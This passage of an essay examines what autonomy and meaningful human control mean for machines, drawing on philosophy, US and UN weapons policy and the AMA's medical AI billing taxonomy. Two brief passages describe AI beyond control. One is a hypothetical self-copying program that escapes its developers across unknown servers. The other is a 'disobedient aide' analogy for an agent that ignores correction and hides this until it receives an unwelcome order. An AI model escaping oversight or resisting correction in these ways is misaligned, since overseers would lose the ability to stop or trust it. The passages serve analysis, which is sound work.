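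A machine can therefore be beyond human control without having any tendency to resist people. Conversely, an AI system that would resist correction if it could is still under control as long as it runs on a computer with no network connection and a person is standing by who knows when to unplug it.

### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

People can also be present and hold a switch without having real control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to say what is missing in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They complained that policymakers and designers used the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. They mention a person whose job is to press a button whenever a light goes on, who may have too little information or too few options to influence the result.

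Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which means that the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two tests into conditions that engineers could design for.

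The first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks a fact when the person would hold it if the fact were true and would not hold it if the fact were false. A program for sorting photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a system can give the right answers without tracking. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program was responding to the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. Because tracking depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, a good record in familiar ones does not prove it.

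The relevant reasons can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even if its driver interprets them eccentrically. Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still respond to every relevant reason on a road closed to cyclists.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. "Tracing" usually means tracing responsibility back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. With machines, responsibility can also be traced to other people, such as a designer or an inspector on whom a pilot had to rely.

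For a weapon to be under meaningful human control, the same person must understand both its limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding.

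Meeting both conditions does not make a machine's behaviour good. A commander might carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands it. They consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

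### Meaningful control when nobody can intervene

Tracking resembles the ability to set a machine's aim, and tracing requires somebody to understand the machine. Neither condition requires that anyone can change the machine's course or stop it while it runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time.

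Suppose an officer who understands a missile thoroughly fires it at an enemy warship. The missile reliably distinguishes warships from ferries and has no radio link. While it is in the air, the two sides declare a ceasefire. The officer now has a strong reason to call it back but no way to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires only a reasonable threshold of responsiveness. A stricter standard, which the missile would fail because it doesn't respond to the ceasefire, would also mean that an arrow escapes meaningful control once it leaves the bow. If the missile meets the reasonable threshold, it is under meaningful human control and beyond control at the same time.

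Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2020 account of meaningful human control, which Battaglia summarises, sets three conditions. A person must be able to act as a fail-safe and prevent a malfunctioning weapon from doing harm, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible, and people rather than machines must make the decisions that affect life, physical integrity and property. The case for a fail-safe is that designers make mistakes about what their machines will respond to. For example, the makers of the wolf program would probably have said that it tracked wolves.

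Wood defends the opposite view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026). He argues that soldiers can have meaningful control of a weapon even if nobody can communicate with it after launch, because they can limit beforehand what it might do. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or deploy it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. Hardware and software can limit the weapon further. A weapon with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away, and its users can program it to switch itself off after an hour.

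Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires people to be in the policy loop. He adds that a duty to control every attack directly would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades, and would cast doubt on long-range artillery and anti-tank mines. He doesn't think any weapon gives its user full control over outcomes. A grenadier can't foresee the path of each fragment but still controls the grenade by choosing when and where to throw it.

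This is a strong argument that people who launch such a weapon remain responsible for it, but a weaker one that they still control it in flight. Wood himself describes these systems as "utterly outside of human control" during deployment. He and the advocates of a fail-safe disagree partly about the word "control", but also about substance, because precautions deal only with dangers that somebody has foreseen. That may be acceptable for a missile that flies for five minutes over open sea, but it is much less acceptable for a mine that may stay in the ground for decades while the front line moves and farmers return.

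Baum and colleagues propose combining the two approaches for AI agents. Before the agent starts, its user writes a "normative agenda" covering the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must return a decision to the user. Afterwards the user reviews what happened and revises the agenda. The professor could add that students take priority, and that the agent must consult her before declining the same student twice. She would then step in rarely, in situations she had chosen in advance. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it.

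Wood separately objects that the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines a smart office thermostat that adjusts the heating to how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, although a visitor is coming whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but Wood insists that the owner still controls it and has simply been careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that how responsive a system must be depends on the setting, and that a thermostat needs to respond to little more than temperature. That answer works for most offices, but here it seems to make control depend on who visits, which is odd if control is a relation between the owner and the thermostat.

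Baum and colleagues discuss another difficulty, attributed to the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. If a system tracks reasons that are good reasons for anyone, such as a reason to prevent suffering, then tracking them can't show who controls it. They reply that many reasons belong to a role. A professor has a duty towards her students because she is their supervisor, so an agent that responds to that duty responds to her reasons in particular. They accept that this restricts their theory to systems that act for someone in a definite role. A self-driving taxi that brakes for a child would need a different explanation.

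### Four machines that show the two senses are independent

The missile has considerable task autonomy and is also beyond control, but either can occur without the other. The table gives an example of each possible combination.

| | Under human control | Beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little task autonomy** | A thermostat at home | A landmine after soldiers have laid it |
| **Much task autonomy** | A chess engine advising a player | A self-copying program on unknown servers |

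A thermostat pursues a simple goal despite a few uncertainties, such as the weather and open windows. Anyone at home can read it, reset it or turn it off.

A chess engine examines millions of positions without human input and recommends a move that its user may not understand. The user can ignore the advice, ask about another move or close the program. A hospital program that drafts treatment plans also leaves the decision to a human, in this case a doctor, even though it deals with more uncertainty and a far greater variety of cases than a chess engine does.

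A landmine does almost nothing except explode when enough weight presses on it. The soldiers who laid it can't call it back, deactivate it from a distance when the war ends, or keep it from exploding under a child. A deminer can remove it, but has to find it first. Wood would say that soldiers who lay anti-tank mines with proper precautions exercise meaningful control. The table covers what anyone can do about a mine once it has been laid.

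A simple computer virus can copy itself with very little task autonomy. A self-copying program would have more if it found its own way into unfamiliar computers, rented more of them with money it earned online, and changed its methods when one failed. If its developers lost track of the copies, any server's owner could still delete the copy on that server, but nobody could stop the program as a whole because nobody would know where all the copies were.

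Neither sense of autonomy implies the other. The landmine is beyond control but has hardly any task autonomy, while the chess engine has a good deal of task autonomy and is not beyond control. One can still cause the other, as when the program's skill at finding new computers helps it escape its authors' control, but four examples can't show how often that happens.

### The loyal aide and the disobedient aide

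The table puts every machine that nobody can correct in the same column, whether or not it would accept correction. To illustrate the difference, suppose a minister sends an aide abroad with cash to buy grain. A week later, she learns that the harvest at home is excellent and the country needs no more grain, so she picks up the phone to stop the purchases.

In one version of the story, a storm has brought down the phone line, and the loyal aide goes on buying grain because, as far as he knows, the minister still wants him to. In the other version, the line works and the aide hears her order to stop, but he says he knows better and goes on buying. The minister can't direct, correct or stop either man, so both are beyond her control, and both will fill the ministry's warehouses with unwanted grain.

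Nyholm's chauffeur gives a passenger indirect control of the car because the chauffeur is "willing and able" to follow instructions. The loyal aide is willing but not able, so repairing the line would restore control within minutes. The repair would not restore control over the disobedient aide, who can already hear the instructions but is unwilling to follow them.

The tracking condition separates the two men more sharply. If the grain on offer were mouldy, the loyal aide would refuse it, because he can see the mould and knows what the minister would want. He fails to respond only to news that can't reach him, whereas the disobedient aide has the news and ignores it. If the minister understood the loyal aide's abilities and accepted responsibility for sending him, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might well say that he remained under meaningful control during the storm, but they could hardly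 say so of the disobedient aide. This seems to favour their theory, since most people would rather employ the loyal aide, though his loyalty doesn't reduce the amount of grain he buys after the harvest.

The minister may also not know which kind of aide she has. While the line is down, she hears nothing from either. When it works, a disobedient aide may carry out every order that suits him, and she will discover his disobedience only when she gives an unwelcome one. A manager can learn a good deal about human subordinates beforehand from training, shared experience and conversation. Baum and colleagues point out that the manager can ask them "do you see why this matters". They doubt that these methods work reliably with AI agents, which have no professional upbringing and whose underlying dispositions may not change through conversation.

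The precautions differ too. With a loyal aide, a second phone would help, as would an instruction to stop buying after three days without contact. That instruction resembles the conditions in a normative agenda under which an agent must hand a decision back. A disobedient aide would ignore the instruction, so the minister needs a precaution that doesn't depend on his cooperation. Wheeler, again following Dennett, notes that one can sometimes control a self-controlling being through the external factors that influence its behaviour. If the minister had kept the cash in a bank account she could freeze, neither aide could have bought much more grain after the harvest, and neither would have been entirely beyond her control.

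## How weapons policy defines autonomy and human control

Armed forces need to know which weapons count as autonomous, because their rules treat those weapons differently. The US Department of Defense's rules, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), define a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

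Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", which means they are designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, the operator of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles can stop it, but the gun still counts as autonomous because it chooses its own targets. The American definition therefore concerns task autonomy, and only in selecting and engaging targets.

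A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may perform many other tasks without help, such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering itself in the final approach. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous. Their users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that, when a missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator chose.

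Many of these missiles accept no commands after launch. The directive would still class the anti-ship missile that nobody could call back after a ceasefire as semi-autonomous, because an officer had chosen the warship as its target. Anyone who took "autonomous" to mean "uncontrollable" would therefore misclassify both the missile and the ship's gun. The directive does not cover landmines, which are beyond control for much longer, unguided munitions, or software for use in cyberspace.

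The directive defines an operator as a person. Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer, infers that a human must make the choice it reserves to the operator. A second program that approved the first program's targets would not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

The ability to stop a weapon affects how much scrutiny it gets. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

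### A tank formation that scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The directive describes this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of target or a particular model of tank does not qualify. An operator may therefore select the tanks now crossing a certain bridge, but not every tank of the same model.

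Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

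Whether the drones are semi-autonomous or autonomous seems to depend on how they know which tanks to look for. If a reconnaissance aircraft has kept every tank in view and sends the drones their positions, the drones are still attacking the vehicles that the operator chose. If nobody has tracked the tanks, the drones can only look for vehicles of the right kind in roughly the right place. The software is then selecting the targets, and a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch has become autonomous in flight. It might hit another unit's tank while the crew is trying to surrender. Confining the search to a small area makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

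The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If they can't, they must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. A swarm that reported the scattering and waited for instructions would return the choice to a person. But this requires a working radio link, which an enemy with tanks may well be able to jam. Without a link, the drones would have to give up the attack, and a commander who badly needs to stop the tanks may not want the drones programmed that way.

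When the tanks split up, whether a person or the software picks the targets changes, and that alone moves the weapon from one category to the other. Anyone's ability to stop the drones stays the same, because it depends on whether the operator has a link to recall them.

### What a weapon can do and what policy allows

Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another in a swarm. According to Just Security, an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone finds a possible target, the operator still decides whether to attack or abort. That puts the operator in the loop, and armed forces are reportedly using the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it could work as an autonomous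 one.

The directive's wording makes such a drone hard to classify. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator selected. An Altius that waits for approval seems to satisfy both definitions. The rules on senior review partly settle the matter. A weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous only if its users do not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any of its modes, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify it to operate outside the exemptions.

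The rule is sensible for a department that can enforce it on its own forces. An enemy or an arms inspector examining a captured drone would have more trouble applying it, because a change of settings can turn the same hardware from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

It can be hard to establish after an attack whether a person or the weapon chose the target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Nobody could have intervened while the data link was missing, but an operator might have chosen the target before the link went down.

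In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous". Just Security applies the phrase to a weapon that is both able and authorised to select and engage targets without human intervention, a definition that could include the ship's gun. Others use it only for weapons that nobody supervises. Under that narrower definition, a company that refused to supply fully autonomous weapons could still supply a swarm of attack drones with one person watching forty of them. Under either definition, it could supply a program that listed targets for officers to approve.

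In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum that also called for faster use of AI in intelligence and warfare. During the review, Just Security argued that the existing definitions should be tightened rather than replaced. It wanted the Pentagon to specify how closely bounded a specific target group must be. It also asked how the definitions would apply to AI agents that plan attacks and propose them to commanders, a use that the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". The directive classifies individual weapon systems, but in a network of sensors, planning software and launchers, most of the autonomy may be in the planning software.

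### Broad and demanding definitions

The ICRC uses a definition close to the American one, based on autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. It leaves aside functions such as navigation. In a working paper, the ICRC (2019) explains that autonomy in the critical functions is a concern because the user is uncertain which specific target the weapon will attack, and when and where. By contrast, a pilot whose aircraft flies itself to the target area can know all of this before releasing a bomb.

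Lundgren and Wood call this broad approach the "standard view" and say that Human Rights Watch and many governments hold it. They object that, taken literally, it would include trained attack dogs and even soldiers, since both select and engage targets without further input. It might also include a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts propaganda to them. Because the definition refers to what a weapon *can* do, a law using it might not apply to a broken weapon until someone repaired it.

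Their own base definition avoids these problems, because it covers only machines and still applies to broken ones. This improves the drafting more than the substance, since few lawyers would have counted a soldier as a weapon system. A more serious objection to the standard view is that it puts landmines, radar-homing missiles, ship defences and the latest drones in one category. A ban on that category would also prohibit defences that navies have relied on for decades.

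This is why Lundgren and Wood want drafters to specify which functions are autonomous. It matters, for example, whether software finds a target or only tracks one that a person found. Drafters could also specify whether designers built the weapon to attack people or equipment. Lundgren and Wood are wary of classing weapons as lethal or non-lethal, because lethality depends so much on use. A hammer can kill, and a large bomb dropped on an empty depot may kill nobody.

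Other definitions require the machine to be much more capable. In 2017 the UK's Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A gun that automatically shoots down missiles could therefore count as autonomous under the American definition but not the British one, because it cannot understand intent. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the British definition served a political aim by letting the government reject autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it already had. The ministry replaced it with a less strict definition in 2022.

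The ethicists Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another demanding definition in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change the rules for moving between those states. Its users deploy it to exert physical force on a person or object, and it can identify, select or attack its target without another agent's intervention. Taddeo and Blanchard say explicitly that people may be in, on or out of the loop, so their definition, like the American one, doesn't depend on whether anybody can stop the weapon.

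Lundgren and Wood have many objections to it:

- **"Agent".** They think that agency implies an ability to take responsibility, which would limit the definition to machines from science fiction.
- **Physical force.** The definition leaves out weapons that jam radios or attack software, although both are now central to war.
- **Purpose.** A drone that carries missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its users sent it only to take pictures, and a self-driving car would become one if an insurgent used it to ram a gate.
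- **Neutrality.** Using a weapon that rewrites its own program would be unlawful, because nobody could test it properly, so a definition that includes this ability settles the legal debate in advance.

The objection about purpose is strong, because a regulator needs to know what a weapon is before anyone sends it on a mission. The objection about neutrality is weaker. Taddeo and Blanchard require a weapon to be able to change its internal states, but say only that it *may* be able to change its rules. A missile changes its internal states whenever its computer updates its estimate of the target's position, and armies can test such missiles. Their use of "agent" is also common in computer science, where the word doesn't imply responsibility.

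In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and listed five traits of the unacceptable kind. They are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control for the whole task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that extend their abilities beyond what people expected. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

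Impossibility of termination concerns being beyond human control, so a weapon with a working off-switch would lack this trait. If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, as the list seems to require, the category is extremely small. It would exclude landmines, because they don't learn, and even an indiscriminate lethal weapon that learns, if it had a working off-switch. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would endanger their own troops.

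The British campaign group Article 36 (2016) also includes control in its suggested definition of these weapons, which is that they have elements of autonomy and operate "without the necessary forms of human control". This fits what campaigners object to, but people would have to agree on which forms of control are necessary before they could apply it.

| Definition | What makes a weapon count | Could an off-switch change the answer? |
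|---|---|---|
| US directive | It can select and engage targets by itself | No |
| ICRC | It has autonomy in selecting and attacking targets | No |
| UK, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent | No |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | It adapts its internal states and can identify, select or attack by itself | No |
| China's "unacceptable" weapons | It has five traits, including that nobody can terminate it | Yes |
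| Article 36 | It has some autonomy and lacks necessary human control | Yes |

### Judgment and control

Governments that define autonomous weapons by what the weapons can do independently still have to specify the role people must have in using them. The US directive requires the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

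There is a good case for letting the required level of human judgment vary. A crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to react, and if someone must approve each shot, the missiles could sink the ship before the crew can stop them. A drone operator watching a building in a town may have an hour, and much more to consider. A single rule would be either impossible to follow in the first situation or too lax for the second. But it's difficult for outsiders to show that a level of judgment was inappropriate when each armed force decides for itself what is appropriate.

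The directive's more detailed requirements are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's AI principles also require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These requirements cover some of the abilities that make up human control, although the main standard refers to judgment.

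Pakistan's delegation distinguished human judgment from human control at the UN talks in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21. Human judgment is deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. An officer who launches a missile and then learns that a ferry has entered the area can judge that the attack should stop, but can't stop it without a communications link to the missile.

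Many campaigners want "meaningful human control". Article 36 says its elements include predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, accountability, and timely human judgement with "a potential for timely intervention". The last element is stricter than the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions, which a weapon can meet without a radio link. Human Rights Watch (2025), which helped found the campaign Stop Killer Robots, treats the UN group's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a related concept.

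That phrase comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its chair drafted a "rolling text" that the members revised from session to session. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that states should ensure human judgement and control through measures that included these:

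- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time.
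- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

People take most of these measures before launch. Even the deactivation measure doesn't require human contact after that, because its "and/or" wording would let a weapon that nobody can contact comply by switching itself off after an hour. Wood, who thinks limits set in advance can amount to meaningful control, could accept nearly all of the list. The ban on changing mission parameters protects the other limits, because a restriction to five miles and one hour would do little if the software could extend it.

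### From the December draft to the September report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system and differs from the December draft in several ways. The draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The report describes a combination of components "operating together", which must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

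Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that these changes leave important questions open. Functional integration implied that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station whose data may help a missile battery, for example, would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided terms they might understand differently. Sari doubts this because things can operate together without being designed as a unit.

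Modern armed forces increasingly connect sensors, software and launchers in networks. One sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere confirm it, and the closest launcher fire. On Sari's reading, the components of an autonomous weapon system could then vary from one attack to the next, and nobody could always list them beforehand. The word "capable" widens the description further, since the description might then include a sensor merely because it could contribute to such an attack. States might have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

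The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that the group's earlier rolling text would not cover AI decision-support systems such as those that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. These systems recommend targets, and a person decides whether to attack. The final wording also requires a capability to engage without human intervention, so it would probably exclude them too, unless someone connected their output directly to a weapon. A person who approves hundreds of recommended targets a day may exercise little judgement, but the weapon is still not autonomous under paragraph 25.

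Lundgren and Wood object to the reference to loss of life. A system that shoots down missiles attacks only equipment, but it can kill people if the debris falls on a town. The December draft said that a weapon was not excluded just because someone could use it without killing anyone. Taken literally, the new wording may cover much the same weapons, since almost anything that can destroy a vehicle can kill the people in it.

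The measures on human control changed more. The draft report of July 2026 had already dropped the limit to military objects, as the ICRC complained in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with a draft from June and found that it had lost the ban on changing targets or mission parameters without human approval, as well as the limit on the number of engagements. The group also dropped an undertaking not to make or acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and a requirement to review modifications that affect how a weapon selects and engages targets. The chair told a preparatory meeting that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

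The group also deleted a prohibition on using these weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The United States called the clause redundant because another one already required users to obey international law. Israel wanted to remove the reference to anticipating effects. It argued that the law requires users to make a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require them to foresee the weapon's own effects. These objections conflict, because the clause could be redundant only if it described the law correctly, and Israel denied that it did. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law. Deleting the clause got the report adopted but left states free to disagree about whether the duty it described exists.

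States had a similar argument over a requirement that a weapon's workings be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel found some of these terms unclear, although a speaker from the University of Nottingham offered definitions and pointed out that engineers already use the terms. Turkey said that nobody could realistically demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan answered that it was asking only for predictable weapons, not for absolute predictability. That seems fair, since armies test artillery shells without expecting absolute reliability from them. None of the four terms is in the final report.

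Delegates also argued over word order. Earlier drafts called for "human judgement and control", and the final report for "control and human judgement". "Human" describes both nouns in the earlier phrase but may describe only "judgement" in the new one, where "control" could mean the kind a thermostat has over a room's temperature. According to Hankyoreh 21, the United States was among those that wanted to remove "human control", while Portugal and Pakistan were among the defenders of the older phrase, who worried that a machine might do the controlling. In a United Nations transcript of the debate, another delegation argued for keeping "human control" because courts would need it to establish who was responsible for a war crime.

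### What states and campaigners wanted next

The expert group could only make recommendations, so its report went to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Before the conference, states disagreed about whether to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that the report fell well short of its hopes because a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted negotiations to begin and said that a mandate for more discussion would resolve nothing.

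Russia wanted discussion to continue. It told the same meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions or prohibitions. It described human control as an important way to ensure that users comply with the law, but held that each state should choose the form of that control. The United States also relied on existing law in the expert group, and the directive shows that it prefers to apply that law through its own tests, legal reviews and senior approval.

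The best argument for this approach is that the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that armed forces know their own equipment and can adapt their procedures faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could make the law easier to obey. Austria has replied that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. The dispute over anticipating a weapon's effects supports Austria's view, because states that all promise to obey the existing law disagree about what it requires.

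The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027 on a binding treaty that would go beyond existing law in two ways, one of which was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", which echoes the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The ICRC thought that in almost any realistic battle, such weapons would create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

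The other was to restore the limit on targets, so that autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may be full of ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change. The rule would make the weapon's task easier by limiting it to targets that it can recognise and that seldom lose their military character. It would work even if nobody could contact the weapon after launch, but it would also prevent armed forces from using autonomous weapons against enemy troops in civilian vehicles, which is a real military disadvantage.

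In its March *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots linked a treaty to accountability, arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. It welcomed draft provisions on training and understandable controls because users need to understand how a weapon works. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report adopted at the UN talks didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

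The review conference gave the expert group a mandate until 2028 but did not decide the legal form of any instrument, so the group may still produce either a binding treaty or a non-binding text.

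## How medicine separates advice from unsupervised action

American medicine has a scheme that classifies AI services by what a doctor still has to do after a program reaches its conclusion, much as weapons rules often depend on whether a person or a program picks the target. The three categories are assistive, augmentative and autonomous. They appear in an appendix to Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to bill for their services, which the American Medical Association (AMA) publishes. The panel that maintains the codes revised the definitions in May 2026, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* has the current wording.

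Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion, so a doctor must interpret its output. A program that marks a suspicious patch on a scan might be assistive. Augmentative software produces a new kind of measurement, such as a risk score, but leaves the conclusion to someone else. The 2025 edition of the appendix, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, gives the example of a program that estimates how badly a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow.

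Autonomous software interprets data and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time. In the appendix, "automatically" refers only to how the algorithm gets from input to output. A program can therefore be autonomous even if nothing happens until a doctor acts on its conclusion. The program's level determines what happens after it reaches that conclusion.

| Class | For a conclusion to take effect | To block it |
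|---|---|---|
| Assistive or augmentative | A doctor must first draw the conclusion | The software has drawn no conclusion to block |
| Autonomous, level I | A doctor must accept the recommendation and carry it out | Nobody has to act |
| Autonomous, level II | Nobody has to act once the time for objecting has passed | A doctor must object before the action starts |
| Autonomous, level III | Nobody has to act | A doctor must intervene after the action has started |

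Suppose a program reads a diabetic patient's blood sugar records and concludes that the patient needs more insulin. At level I, it recommends a higher dose, and the dose stays the same if the doctor never sees the recommendation. At level II, it alerts the doctor that the dose will rise at six o'clock, and the dose rises even if she misses the alert. At level III, it raises the dose and keeps adjusting it until she intervenes. According to the appendix, she is expected to review the program's performance, typically over many adjustments.

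The hospital program that drafts treatment plans would probably count as autonomous at level I, although it would rate only four out of ten on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A patient who hears that a clinic uses "autonomous AI" may well imagine something closer to level III.

The 2025 wording allowed a doctor to override level II software but added that the software's choice "may require physician action to implement", which made the level hard to distinguish from level I. The current wording drops that phrase and requires a reasonable opportunity to stop the action beforehand. None of its levels describes unsupervised software, and it requires doctors to oversee level III software, where the 2025 version only required them to take the initiative if they wanted to contest what the software did.

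The appendix helps companies and the panel write the wording of billing codes. It does not license software or check that doctors read their alerts. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes under the scheme, in fields including cardiology, eye care and insulin dosing.

### When advice becomes a medical device

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exclusion. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about patients or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also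 let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. If decision-support software fails any of these tests, the FDA regulates it as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

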